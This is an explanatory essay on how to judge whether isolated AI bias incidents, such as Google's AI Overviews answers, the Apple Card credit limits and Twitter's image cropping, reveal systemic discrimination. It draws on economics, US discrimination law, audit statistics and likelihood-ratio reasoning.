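# Whether isolated AI bias incidents indicate systemic discrimination: auditing methods and their limits

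## What counts as an isolated incident and as systemic discrimination

An AI bias incident is a reported event in which an AI system appears to have treated someone unfairly or offensively because of a group they belong to. Organisations use AI to screen job applicants, score borrowers, flag benefit claims and answer search queries, sometimes for millions of people, so when one incident is reported, others may have gone unreported. The company responsible often issues a patch, a quick change that stops the reported result but may not remove its cause. Finding out whether the incident is part of a wider pattern requires an audit, a planned test or examination of whether the system treats groups differently.

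A case from August 2026 shows the usual course of events. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, reported that a Google search for "I'm alone with an African" brought up an AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results, with advice to leave the area or call emergency services. A Reddit user had spotted the problem. The two reporters reproduced it and got similar advice about people from India and several other countries. Within days Fraga (2026), in *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*, reported that Google had corrected the answers. The argument went on regardless. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) described accusations of racial bias sweeping the French media, and Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026)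 covered a test by the broadcaster DW in which Indians and other nationalities drew different answers. (That story came out after the correction, which does not establish that DW ran its test after the correction.)

An incident of this kind may be a chance error that could affect anyone, a local defect confined to a few inputs, such as one odd phrasing, or part of a systemic pattern that repeatedly disadvantages a group. The early evidence in the Google case fitted more than one of these explanations. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, the information-retrieval researcher Bhaskar Mitra (2026) describes reproducing a hostile answer for "muslim" and getting nothing comparable for "christian" or "hindu". But other users had reported harmful answers for other religions and identities, and Mitra thought the results almost certainly varied with place, time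 and user, and possibly with random sampling of the model's output.

People also disagreed about whether "racist" was the right word for a machine. The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026) presented two Belgian views. Patrick Charlier, the director of the equality body Unia, had said in June that AI can be racist. The computer scientist Hugues Bersini objected that racism involves taking a position or having negative feelings, and that AI has neither feelings nor intentions but reflects the people who supply its data and write its algorithms. The two positions are closer than they look, because Bersini's objection is about motive, and a system without motives can still leave one group worse off.

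### Three meanings of "systemic"

In *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"*, McMillon (2024) argues that law, sociology, public health and economics use the phrase "systemic discrimination" differently, and that this vagueness has held back research and public debate. Three meanings matter most in arguments about AI.

Systemic discrimination can mean **a pattern in one system**, where the disadvantage recurs across the decisions of a single employer or piece of software. Lawyers often use the term this way. For example, Open Casebook's *Pattern-or-Practice Discrimination*, a law teaching text, contrasts discrimination that is systemic in an employer's hiring practice with discrimination in an individual case.

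**Inherited disadvantage** occurs when a system takes in records, scores or credentials that discrimination elsewhere has already shaped, and passes the effect on. McMillon gives the example of criminal records. If past injustice has left Black Americans more likely to have one, employers who avoid applicants with records will hire fewer Black workers even if they never consider race. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses "systemic bias" in roughly this way, for institutional practices that favour some social groups and are reflected in datasets. According to the paper, this can happen without anyone being consciously prejudiced.

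**Repetition across organisations.** A person faces the same disadvantage at one employer or lender after another. Schwartz and colleagues warn that extending large models across industries makes the damage larger and spreads it faster.

Any of these can occur without the others. A hypothetical résumé screener might ignore names but lower scores for gaps in employment. Swapping names would reveal no pattern, but if discrimination by earlier employers has given one group more gaps, the screener would pass on that disadvantage. Another screener, used by one small firm, might have a coding error that discards every application from a women's college. This would be a pattern in one system, even though it involves no biased records or second organisation.

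People can disagree about whether a tool is systemically biased because they have different kinds of discrimination in mind. A vendor might swap the names on ten thousand résumés, see no change in the scores and announce that the tool has no systemic problem. A critic might reply that the tool is thoroughly systemic because it learned from decades of biased hiring. The vendor is using evidence about one kind of discrimination to deny another. The critic's argument is also incomplete, because a history of biased hiring makes an inherited disadvantage plausible but does not establish that this tool passes it on, or how much.

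### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

The economics paper *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the most exact definitions available. It starts with a decision-maker who sees a person's group, $g$, and other information, $s$, such as a test score or a work history, and uses a rule, $A(g, s)$, to make a decision. The paper then defines three quantities.

- Direct discrimination: people with the same $s$ get different decisions because they belong to different groups, so $A(w, s) \neq A(b, s)$.
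- Total discrimination: equally qualified members of the two groups have different chances of a given decision, for whatever reason.
- Systemic discrimination: the difference that would remain among equally qualified people if both groups faced the same rule. It arises because $s$ itself differs between them, thanks to discrimination in other decisions.

Total discrimination is the sum of the direct and the systemic part. (This use of "systemic" covers inherited disadvantage only. McMillon calls the definition precise but much narrower than the notions in other social sciences, and prefers to call discrimination systemic when connections between parts of society amplify an initial injustice.)

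Bohren and colleagues illustrate the split with cancer screening. A nurse gives each patient a risk score, and a doctor who sees the score decides whether to recommend screening. The nurse tends to give Black patients lower scores than white patients with the same medical history. The doctor then screens white patients at medium or high risk, but Black patients only at high risk. Some invented numbers make the arithmetic visible:

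| Risk score | White patients | Black patients with the same history |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% |
| High | 40% | 30% |

The doctor recommends screening for 80% of the white patients and 30% of the Black patients, a gap of 50 percentage points. If the doctor applied the white threshold to everyone, 60% of the Black patients would get a recommendation. The remaining gap of 20 points is systemic and comes from the nurse's scores, while the other 30 points are direct and come from the doctor's double standard. The split depends on which threshold is applied to everyone. With the stricter threshold, the systemic part falls to 10 points and the direct part rises to 40. The definition allows either comparison, so a statement like "most of the gap is systemic" needs to specify which threshold was used.

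A bigger choice is how to define "equally qualified". Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study the same doctors and reach different answers. The first randomly assigns Black and white patients to identical ready-made files and finds that doctors are slightly less likely to recommend screening for white patients. The second gives the patients identical histories to tell but lets a nurse write them down. Doctors are then slightly more likely to recommend screening for white patients, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language. The third ignores the files, tests everyone for cancer and compares patients with the same true condition. This economist finds that doctors are much more likely to recommend screening for white patients, because Black patients with the same cancer status know less about their family's medical history.

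They have picked different starting points, and none of them has made a mistake. Each leaves out discrimination that happened before the starting point. At one extreme, an analyst who treats people as equally qualified only when everything in the file matches cannot find any systemic discrimination, while at the other, an analyst who treats everyone as equally qualified counts the whole raw gap between the groups as discrimination. Most disputes about a biased system involve a choice like this, usually unstated. The published version, Bohren, Hull and Imas's *Systemic Discrimination* (2025), adds two field experiments, on race and on gender in hiring.

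### Griggs and the diploma requirement

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black employees challenged the rules for moving between departments at a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965, the company had kept Black workers in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. When it ended that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor and introduced two general aptitude tests.

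The diploma rule did not mention race, but in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court also pointed to the inferior education that the Black employees had received in segregated schools. The diploma did not measure ability to do the work. White employees without one who had joined before the company introduced the requirement still performed satisfactorily and won promotions. The Court ruled that the company could not use the diploma requirement or the tests. It said that good intentions do not redeem procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to job capability.

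Bohren and colleagues use Griggs as their leading example. Duke Power's diploma requirement treated Black and white workers with the same schooling alike, so there was no direct discrimination. But among workers equally able to do the job, Black workers were less likely to hold the diploma, so there was total discrimination, all of it systemic. An auditor who matched workers on education would have found no discrimination at Duke Power.

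### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the "standard operating procedure"

US law has its own pair of terms, and the Court set them out in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). In disparate treatment, an employer treats some people less favourably because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Proof of a discriminatory motive is critical, though a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment alone. Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face but fall more harshly on one group, and that business necessity cannot justify. It requires no proof of motive. (The federal government's appetite for enforcing it has changed since.)

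The legal terms match the economists' terms only approximately. Direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment but doesn't require a motive. Total discrimination comes close to disparate impact if "equally qualified" means equally good at the job, because that standard, like business necessity, allows for differences that matter to the work. Bersini's point that software has no intentions therefore has some force against a charge of disparate treatment but none against a charge of disparate impact.

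*Teamsters* also contains the best-known legal line between an isolated act and a pattern. The government had sued T.I.M.E.-D.C., a nationwide trucking company, for keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its better-paid long-distance driving jobs. To win, the government had to prove that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure -- the regular, rather than the unusual, practice," not just that there had been "isolated or 'accidental' or sporadic discriminatory acts."

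The government did so with both statistics and testimony. In March 1971, 8 of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames, although those groups made up 5% and 4% of its 6,472 employees. Witnesses described more than 40 specific instances of discrimination, which the Court said "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life." The company objected that statistics alone can never prove a pattern, and that general population figures could not be used to tell who was fit to drive a truck. The Court replied that statistics are proper evidence, though open to rebuttal, and pointed to a narrower comparison. Of the white employees who already drove for the company, 62% had long-distance jobs, compared with 7% of the Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers. This answers much of the objection because it compares people who already drove for the same company, rather than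 relying on figures for local residents.

The company had hired more minority drivers by then, but the Court held that its later changes could not erase the earlier illegal conduct. Similarly, patching an AI system may end a pattern of discrimination, but it is not evidence that the pattern never existed.

In the same judgment, however, the Court upheld the company's seniority system, which carried earlier disadvantage forward. A city driver who moved to long-distance work lost the seniority built up in the old job and started at the bottom. The rule applied to everyone, but it most disadvantaged people whom the company had earlier kept out of long-distance driving. The Court acknowledged that such a system would seem to be unlawful under the reasoning in Griggs, but allowed it because the statute exempts genuine seniority systems. A disadvantage can therefore be systemic in the economists'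 sense and still be lawful.

Senator Hubert Humphrey told the Senate in 1964 that a single, isolated act of discrimination by one business would not amount to a "pattern or practice", but that repeated acts by one company could, as could discrimination by several companies in the same industry.

### Selection rates and error rates

Audits of hiring tools mostly report two figures. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable result, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 60% of men and 45% of women, the women's impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Schwartz and colleagues quote the four-fifths rule from the federal employment guidelines, under which agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Courts have also looked at statistical significance to judge whether chance could explain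 the gap. Here, "adverse impact" means a gap that fails the four-fifths rule and is statistically significant.

The significance requirement matters a good deal for small employers. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.75 however many people apply. But if the tool favoured neither sex, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 with 100 men and 100 women, and about a third of the time with 20 of each.

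By the census figures in Griggs, the diploma requirement has an impact ratio of 12/34, or about 0.35, for Black men. But an impact ratio measures the raw gap without adjusting for qualifications, so it cannot separate direct from systemic discrimination, or either from a real difference in qualifications. It also depends on whether acceptances or rejections are compared. If a tool accepts 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.98, which is close to parity, but the tool rejects members of the second group twice as often.

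For systems that look for wrongdoing or risk, auditors often compare false positive rates instead. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who don't have what the system is looking for, such as the share of honest benefit claimants marked as suspected fraudsters. This comparison uses the true outcome to judge who is equally qualified, as the economist who tested everyone for cancer did. It requires knowing who was honest, which auditors can't determine from the system's own flags.

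## What a single incident can tell us

We need many of an AI system's decisions to calculate its selection rate or false positive rate, and an incident gives us only one. Several scholars argue that an incident can still reveal a good deal because of what we already know about how companies build these systems.

### The glitch as a symptom

In *Race after Technology*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019) opens a chapter on this question with an incident from 2013. During a drive through Brooklyn, Google Maps directed Allison Bland, a media specialist at Princeton, to turn right on "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The software had taken the X in Malcolm X's name for a Roman numeral. Bland tweeted that she then "knew there were no black engineers working there". *Discriminatory data*, a review of the book in Radical Philosophy, explains her reasoning, which is that a Black engineer would have recognised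 and corrected the error.

Benjamin concedes that getting a computer to read X as ten was a hard-won achievement. She sees a problem in the software doing what its designers wanted, because their priorities decided which problems counted as worth solving. She asks readers to treat a glitch as "a form of evidence, illuminating underlying flaws in a corrupted system".

Benjamin compares the case with that of Donald Sterling, who owned the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team. In 2014, a recording of Sterling objecting to a friend's public association with Black people caused a scandal. His long record of refusing to rent homes to Black and Latino tenants had drawn much less attention. Benjamin argues that the recording should have alerted people to the housing discrimination. The incident did reflect a wider pattern of discrimination, but people could confirm this only because there was separate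 evidence about the housing.

Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, objects to the word "glitch". In Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias* (2023), she says people use it to mean a temporary blip that is easy to fix in the code, when the real problem goes much deeper. *More Than a Glitch*, net.wars' review of her book, describes how she distinguishes a glitch from a bug, a substantial fault that deserves attention. The reviewer's example of a glitch is the fly in the film *Brazil* that gets stuck in a typewriter and sends the wrong man to prison. The error is catastrophic for one family but is still a one-off, so an incident's severity is a poor guide to whether it is systemic.

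Broussard expects bugs because of the data. Corbyn, in *Bias between the zeroes and ones*, asked her whether more representative data would solve the problem. Broussard replied that mortgage-approval algorithms had been 40–80% more likely to deny borrowers of colour than white borrowers, because they learned from past lending in a country with a long history of discrimination. No better records exist to replace the old ones. (A figure like that requires a comparison of many applications, so it supports her view of mortgage software without showing that one refused mortgage would have revealed the problem.)

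A single case can be very informative, though. American Scientist (2023) recounts another of Broussard's examples, in which the National Football League used race in the algorithm that set compensation for brain injuries, and Black players received thousands of dollars less. Because the algorithm applied a fixed rule, learning how it calculated one Black player's payment would have shown how it treated the others.

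Safiya Noble, who studies search engines, started from a single search in 2010, when the first Google result for "black girls" was a pornographic site. By August 2012, pornography no longer led the results for that phrase, but Noble found that it still dominated results for Latina and Asian girls. Digital Trends quotes Noble as coming to believe that "this wasn't just happening in a random way". Benjamin cites Noble's wider conclusion that algorithmic oppression is "fundamental to the operating system of the web". Noble's searches are better evidence than an isolated screenshot because they cover several groups and dates, but they come from one search engine, which is not enough to support a claim about the whole web.

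### Why one system might resemble another

To get from one incident to a pattern, these writers rely on premises about what AI systems have in common.

Bano and Zowghi (2026) argue that models learn society's associations, such as leadership with men or technical skill with lighter skin, and repeat them on a larger scale. If many companies train their models on the same records, a fault in one product is a reason to suspect the others.

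Benjamin says that programmers come from a narrow range of racial, gender and class backgrounds. They may therefore overlook the same things when they design and test their products.

Noble blames search engines' dependence on advertising. Benjamin points out that searches for "Black girls" later produced much better results, and argues that the technical capacity had always existed but awareness and incentives were lacking.

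All of this makes a pattern more plausible before anyone reports an incident, but we can't tell from it how large the pattern is or which products have it. Two companies can start with the same web pages but filter them and adjust their models differently.

In *Race After Technology*, a Data & Society talk, Benjamin introduces facial recognition in policing with a viral video of a soap dispenser that did not respond to darker skin. A dispenser typically senses light reflected from a hand, while facial recognition learns from photographs, so bad training data can't explain why both would fail on darker skin. Both failures could occur because developers tested mainly on light skin. The video is a reason to test facial recognition on darker skin, but it can't replace that test.

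### The denominator objection

The opposing case starts from the size of these systems. When Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in 2024, users shared screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to use glue to stick cheese to pizza. Google said in its account of the episode, *AI Overviews*, that many of the screenshots were fake and that some of the real answers came from questions almost nobody asks. It said some errors were bound to occur with billions of queries a day, and that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview.

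Ordinary mistakes are far more common. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the start-up Oumi, on behalf of the New York Times, analysed 4,326 searches and judged 91% of the newer model's answers correct. Google said the study had "serious holes". According to Popular Science's *Study*, Google will process over five trillion searches in 2026, or about 570 million an hour. If only a tenth of those searches produced an Overview, an error rate of 9% would mean about 5 million wrong answers an hour. Some of those answers would concern minority groups even if the system treated everyone alike.

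The public then sees a very unusual selection of the errors. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that the media tend to report surprising or controversial incidents, and that only a small fraction of those reach the public AI Incident Database. A racist answer is much more likely to make the news than a wrong bus timetable.

A striking incident doesn't show how common a problem is. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident databases cannot measure risk unless we also know how widely people use the systems and how often they report problems. Self-driving cars are a rare exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it also has records of the miles driven, so analysts can calculate collisions per mile. But outsiders don't know how many people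 asked Google about being alone with someone of a particular nationality and got a harmless answer.

A similar objection succeeded in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether about one and a half million female employees could sue as a class, not whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. As National Law Review's *US Supreme Court Rejects Gender Discrimination Class Action Against Wal-Mart* explains, the plaintiffs offered accounts from 120 women. The majority found this insufficient because it amounted to one account for every 12,500 class members and involved only 235 of the company's 3,400 stores. The Court wanted some "glue" connecting the reasons for millions of decisions by local supervisors. An AI system's decisions are more closely connected because the same software makes them all, but that software can still fail on some inputs and work properly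 on others.

The objection also weakens any reassurance drawn from a low number of reports, which can mean either little harm or little reporting. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, judge that a chatbot's shocking output is very likely to enter a database, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never do so. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its method favours sudden, alarming events over harm that builds up slowly.

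Google's figure of one in 7 million has a related weakness, because an average over all queries can hide a high rate of violations on a few. Suppose one query in 10 million asks about being alone with a member of some ethnic group, and every answer to such a query is hostile. If there were no other violations, the overall rate would be one in 10 million, which is lower than Google's figure.

Selective reporting also limits the critics' statistics. Bano and Zowghi found that almost half of the reported incidents they reviewed involved diversity or inclusion, but the share among all AI errors could be much smaller or larger.

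### What each explanation predicts

Both sides can agree that the incident happened and still disagree about how the rest of the system behaves. The three explanations imply different behavior there, so people can test much of the disagreement.

| | Chance error | Local defect | Systemic pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar inputs | The fault rarely returns, even on the same input | The fault returns on the same input or a few close variants | Many different inputs about the group produce related faults |
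| Error rates by group | About equal | About equal overall, because the defect affects few inputs | Higher for one group across many inputs |
| After a narrow patch | Little visible change, because the fault was already rare | The fault stops | The reported input improves but related ones still fail |
| Other systems | Unrelated errors | No matching fault, unless they share the defective part | Matching faults where they share the cause, such as training data |

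Some of these predictions can fail even when the pattern is real. A pattern can exist in only one system, so finding no bias in competitors' systems does not rule it out. A test that only swaps names can miss inherited disadvantage, as with the résumé screener that gave lower scores to people with gaps in employment.

The "Malcolm Ten" error would have been easy to investigate by checking how the software read Brooklyn's Avenue X and Avenue V. If it called them "Avenue Ten" and "Avenue Five", it was misreading letters in street names generally. That fault could still matter more to some people than others, since "Malcolm Ten" could insult people in a way that "Avenue Ten" would not. If the software read both avenues correctly but often misread streets named after Black figures, Benjamin's interpretation would gain a lot of support. Neither result would establish that Google had no Black engineers,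 since a diverse team could also miss one street name among millions.

The Google incident of August 2026 provides more evidence. Reporters reproduced the hostile answer, which makes a chance error less likely, and similar answers about other nationalities show that the defect was not confined to one country's name. But these searches used much the same odd wording, "I'm alone with", so a defect in how the system handled that phrase could explain the answers. That defect alone would not explain why Mitra's results differed between religions. To separate the remaining explanations, testers would need to try many phrasings and repeat each for every group. Re-tests after the patch could then show whether Google had fixed more than the reported searches.

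### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another with the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence if there is a systemic pattern})}{P(\text{evidence if there are only chance errors})}$$

A likelihood ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as likely under a systemic pattern as without one. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way, so even a shocking incident should not change anyone's mind about whether the pattern exists.

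To put the denominator objection in numbers, suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers and chance alone makes one in 100 million offensive about a particular group. That would produce about ten offensive answers, and the probability of at least one is 0.99995. If a systemic pattern made such answers ten times as common, that probability would be practically 1. If somebody reports every such answer, the likelihood ratio for "there has been an incident" is therefore also practically 1, so knowing that an incident occurred barely helps distinguish a systemic pattern from chance.

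The result is different for a small system. Suppose a résumé screener has handled 200 applicants from one group, and that chance errors would wrongly reject one applicant in 10,000, while a systemic fault would wrongly reject one in 100. The probability of at least one wrongful rejection is about 2% in the first case and 87% in the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 44, so one confirmed incident would be strong evidence of a systemic fault.

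How much an incident should change someone's belief also depends on what they believed beforehand. Their new odds are their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is 44 here. A person who thought the odds of a systemic fault were 1 to 50 would now put them at 44 to 50, a probability of about 47%. Someone who started at 1 to 5 would reach about 90%.

Much of the dispute between the two camps reflects the difference between starting odds and the likelihood ratio. Benjamin, Broussard and Noble mostly give reasons for high starting odds, such as biased data and teams that lack diversity. The denominator objection is about the likelihood ratio, which determines how much an incident should change those odds. A person can accept both arguments and conclude that a system is probably biased, while learning almost nothing from the latest screenshot.

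Evidence better distinguishes between possible explanations when it is more specific than "an error occurred". A fault that recurs in ten out of ten tests would be very unlikely if errors were random, but a local defect and a systemic pattern would explain it equally well. Related faults on differently worded inputs help tell these two apart.

### Ten reports, five from one group

Unlike a single report, several reports can look like a pattern. Suppose users report ten errors in a system, and five of them concern a group that makes up 10% of users. If errors affect everyone at the same rate and everyone is equally likely to report them, each report has a 10% chance of concerning the group. The probability that five or more of the ten reports would concern the group is then about 0.0016, or one in 600, which looks like strong evidence of bias.

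But suppose that members of the group report errors five times as readily as other users, perhaps because a campaign has asked them to. The expected share of reports about the group is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 5}{0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.36$$

and the probability of five or more rises to about 0.26. A result that seemed almost impossible by chance would now happen about one time in four, with no difference in how the system treats people.

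If everyone reports equally readily but the group suffers five times as many errors, the same calculation gives the same answer, 0.26. The likelihood ratio between "five times the errors" and "five times the reporting" is therefore exactly 1. The ten reports are evidence against both rates being equal, but we can't tell from them which one differs. Another thousand reports would not help unless someone also measured the error rate or the reporting rate separately.

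The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent. If one Reddit post leads four more people to try the same search, the five reports describe one discovery. And it assumes that someone chose the group in advance. If the users fall into ten equal groups, and critics pick whichever has the most reports, the chance that at least one group reaches five is about 0.016, ten times the original figure. Formal tests on collected reports have to account for both problems.

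### What one incident does establish

A genuine report shows that the failure is possible. If a company has said its system never produces such a result, that claim is false, however many other results were fine. Reports need to be checked, given the fake screenshots that Google described. If the system's output varies, though, failing to reproduce an answer does not prove that the report is fake.

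An incident also shows that the company's testing missed the failure, unless the company knew about it and released the system anyway. Google says that before launch it had people try to provoke bad answers, evaluated samples of typical queries and ran tests on a portion of search traffic. Tests like these can miss rare failures. If one query in a million goes wrong, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including a failure. Testers can use an incident to decide which unusual queries to add to their tests.

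According to Digital Trends, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney noticed that her search results came with ads asking "Have you ever been arrested?", while those of white colleagues did not. She followed this up with a study, which found that Google's ad system linked names more common among Black people to ads about arrest records.

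## Incidents that were later investigated in full

Sweeney could test a suspicion of bias with a search engine and a list of names. Most people who suspect bias can't, because the evidence is in a bank's files or a police database. Four well-known complaints, however, led to inquiries with better access or to laboratory tests of the technology involved. The results supported some of the complaints much more than others.

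### The Apple Card

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, with Goldman Sachs deciding who got credit and how much. On November 7, a tech entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times higher than his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law treats most of what a couple acquires during marriage as belonging to both. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*. Within days, the bank reviewed both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands', but this did not show whether other accounts had the same problem.

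The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, then investigated and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints. They analysed the data with regression, which estimates how much outcomes differ between groups while holding other recorded characteristics constant, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The regulator also found no policy of giving women lower credit limits and no sign that the bank intentionally judged them by a different standard. It concluded that there was no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether disparate treatment or disparate impact.

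The bank could also explain its decision on everyone who had complained to the regulator, using factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many couples who believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms had different credit records. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Apple's rules made these differences more visible because the card did not allow authorised users (people who spend on someone else's account). Each spouse had to apply separately, and the couple could then compare limits.

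The inquiry did not test whether discrimination had shaped those credit records. Suppose a bank gives a limit of $20,000 to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $5,000 to anyone without, and that 60% of husbands but only 30% of wives have one. The average limit is then $14,000 for husbands and $9,500 for wives. A regression that holds mortgages constant shows no gap, because men and women with the same record get the same limit. But if the wives are just as likely to repay, they are equally qualified and still get $4,500 less on average. If discrimination elsewhere kept their names off the mortgages, this is systemic discrimination in Bohren, Hull and Imas's sense, and the regression cannot detect it.

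The New York State Department of Financial Services also said in its report that income, assets and credit history often reflect past racial and gender discrimination, so a lender that lawfully uses nothing else can still pass that discrimination on. It called unequal access to credit a systemic problem and said that its findings on the Apple Card did not prove otherwise. News that the regulator had "cleared" the algorithm would therefore be accurate only about direct discrimination.

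Outsiders can't check the statistical result very closely, because the report gives no figure for the gap between men and women, before or after adjustment, and no full list of the characteristics held constant. It is therefore unclear how small a difference counted as "similar". The data also covered only New York. The couple whose complaint started the inquiry lived in a community property state, which New York is not, so they were presumably not in the data.

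### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter used software to crop large photos for previews. The software predicted how strongly each point in a photo would attract people's gaze, then placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users began posting examples in which the preview showed a white face and cut out a Black one. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes a Zoom screenshot in which the preview showed a white user instead of his Black colleague, and a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell in which it showed McConnell.

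Twitter had tested its image-cropping system before launch by pairing faces from different groups, but it had not published the method, an omission it called an oversight in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. One user independently tested the software with 92 pairs of faces from a research collection. On plain white backgrounds, it favoured the Black faces, the opposite of what the viral examples suggested.

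Twitter's researchers had access to the model and could run as many trials as they liked. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) used celebrity photos from Wikidata, sorted into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they joined a random photo from each group side by side and recorded which person the software chose, repeating this 10,000 times. If group made no difference, the software would choose each group 50% of the time.

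Twitter's image-cropping software chose white people over Black people about 54% of the time. The gap was larger among women (57% for white women) than among men (52% for white men), according to the BBC's *Twitter finds racial bias in image-cropping AI*. The preference for women over men was stronger, at 58%, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The two preferences added up when a white woman appeared next to a Black man, and the software chose the woman 63.5% of the time.

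These figures can be converted to impact ratios and tested against the four-fifths rule, although that rule was written for employment and has no legal force here. The ratio for Black people against white people is 46/54, or 0.85, which passes the rule's 0.80 threshold. The ratios for Black women against white women (0.75) and Black men against white women (0.57) fall below it.

The viral posts were therefore right about the direction of the racial bias but made it look larger than it was. They were also very weak evidence. If the software favours white faces 54% of the time, it is only 1.08 times as likely (0.54/0.50) to pick the white face in a randomly chosen pair as it would be with no bias. Ten such results in a row are only about 2.2 times as likely. Users also did not choose pairs at random, since a preview showing the "wrong" face was far more likely to spread. The experiment with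 92 pairs had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it could not have reliably detected a bias of 4 points, which would take roughly 1,200 pairs.

The software always picked the highest-scoring point, so everyone who uploaded a given picture got the same crop, and repeating the test on that picture would not have helped. Yee and colleagues argue that this rule magnifies small differences, because a face that scores very slightly lower than its neighbour is passed over every time. Everyone who sees a widely shared picture is therefore shown the same person.

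To look for causes, the researchers also scored each photo separately and compared the scores. The preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women shrank, while the preference for women over men remained. The software was evidently responding to the combined picture. Contrast is one possible explanation, since most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. This would also explain the opposite result on white backgrounds. The researchers call the explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the disparity.

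The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The published margin of error, about 1 percentage point, covers only the random drawing of pairs from this collection, which contained just 213 photos of white women. A collection with lighter backgrounds might produce a different gap, or even reverse it.

Testing gave less support to a second complaint. Some users had accused the software of a "male gaze" because it sometimes cropped women to their bodies instead of their faces. In 100 photos of each sex, chosen to make such crops more likely, the software cropped away from the head at most three times per sex, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. A sample of 100 can't rule out a small difference between the sexes, but such crops were evidently not common. Twitter decided that people should choose their own crops, which removed the problem without requiring the company to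 determine its cause.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

In February 2025, a woman in Manhattan told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. She described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds. In April, the police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. Location data from his phone put him about 12 miles away at the time of the crime. He spent more than two days in jail, and the case was not dismissed until July.

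The New York Times' *How the N.Y.P.D.’s Facial Recognition Tool Landed the Wrong Man* (2025) reconstructs how this happened. An investigator ran a still from surveillance video through software that searches a database of arrest photos for the most similar faces. An examiner chose Williams from the results and wrote a report warning that he was only a "possible match" and that this was not enough for an arrest. Detectives then put his photo in a line-up of six Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and the woman picked him. She believed the man worked for Amazon, but the police never asked the company who had been delivering to the building.

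The usual facial recognition unit had found no match. According to a letter from the Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers represented Williams, a unit of the police Intelligence Division produced the match a few hours later. The police department said that it never makes an arrest based on facial recognition alone, and that the victim's identification provided the evidence for the charge. But that identification was not independent of the match, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, which made a witness who had seen that man more likely to pick Williams by mistake.

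Supporters of facial recognition called the earlier wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit an isolated mistake, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. The United States now has more than a dozen known cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine by March 2026 and noted that most of the people involved were not white, though one white woman from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail. No one can calculate an error rate from these cases. New York's police, for example, use the technology thousands of times a year but do not track how often it succeeds or fails, according to The New York Times. The cases also do not show whether the software makes more mistakes about Black people or the police search for Black suspects more often, a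 question laboratory tests can help answer.

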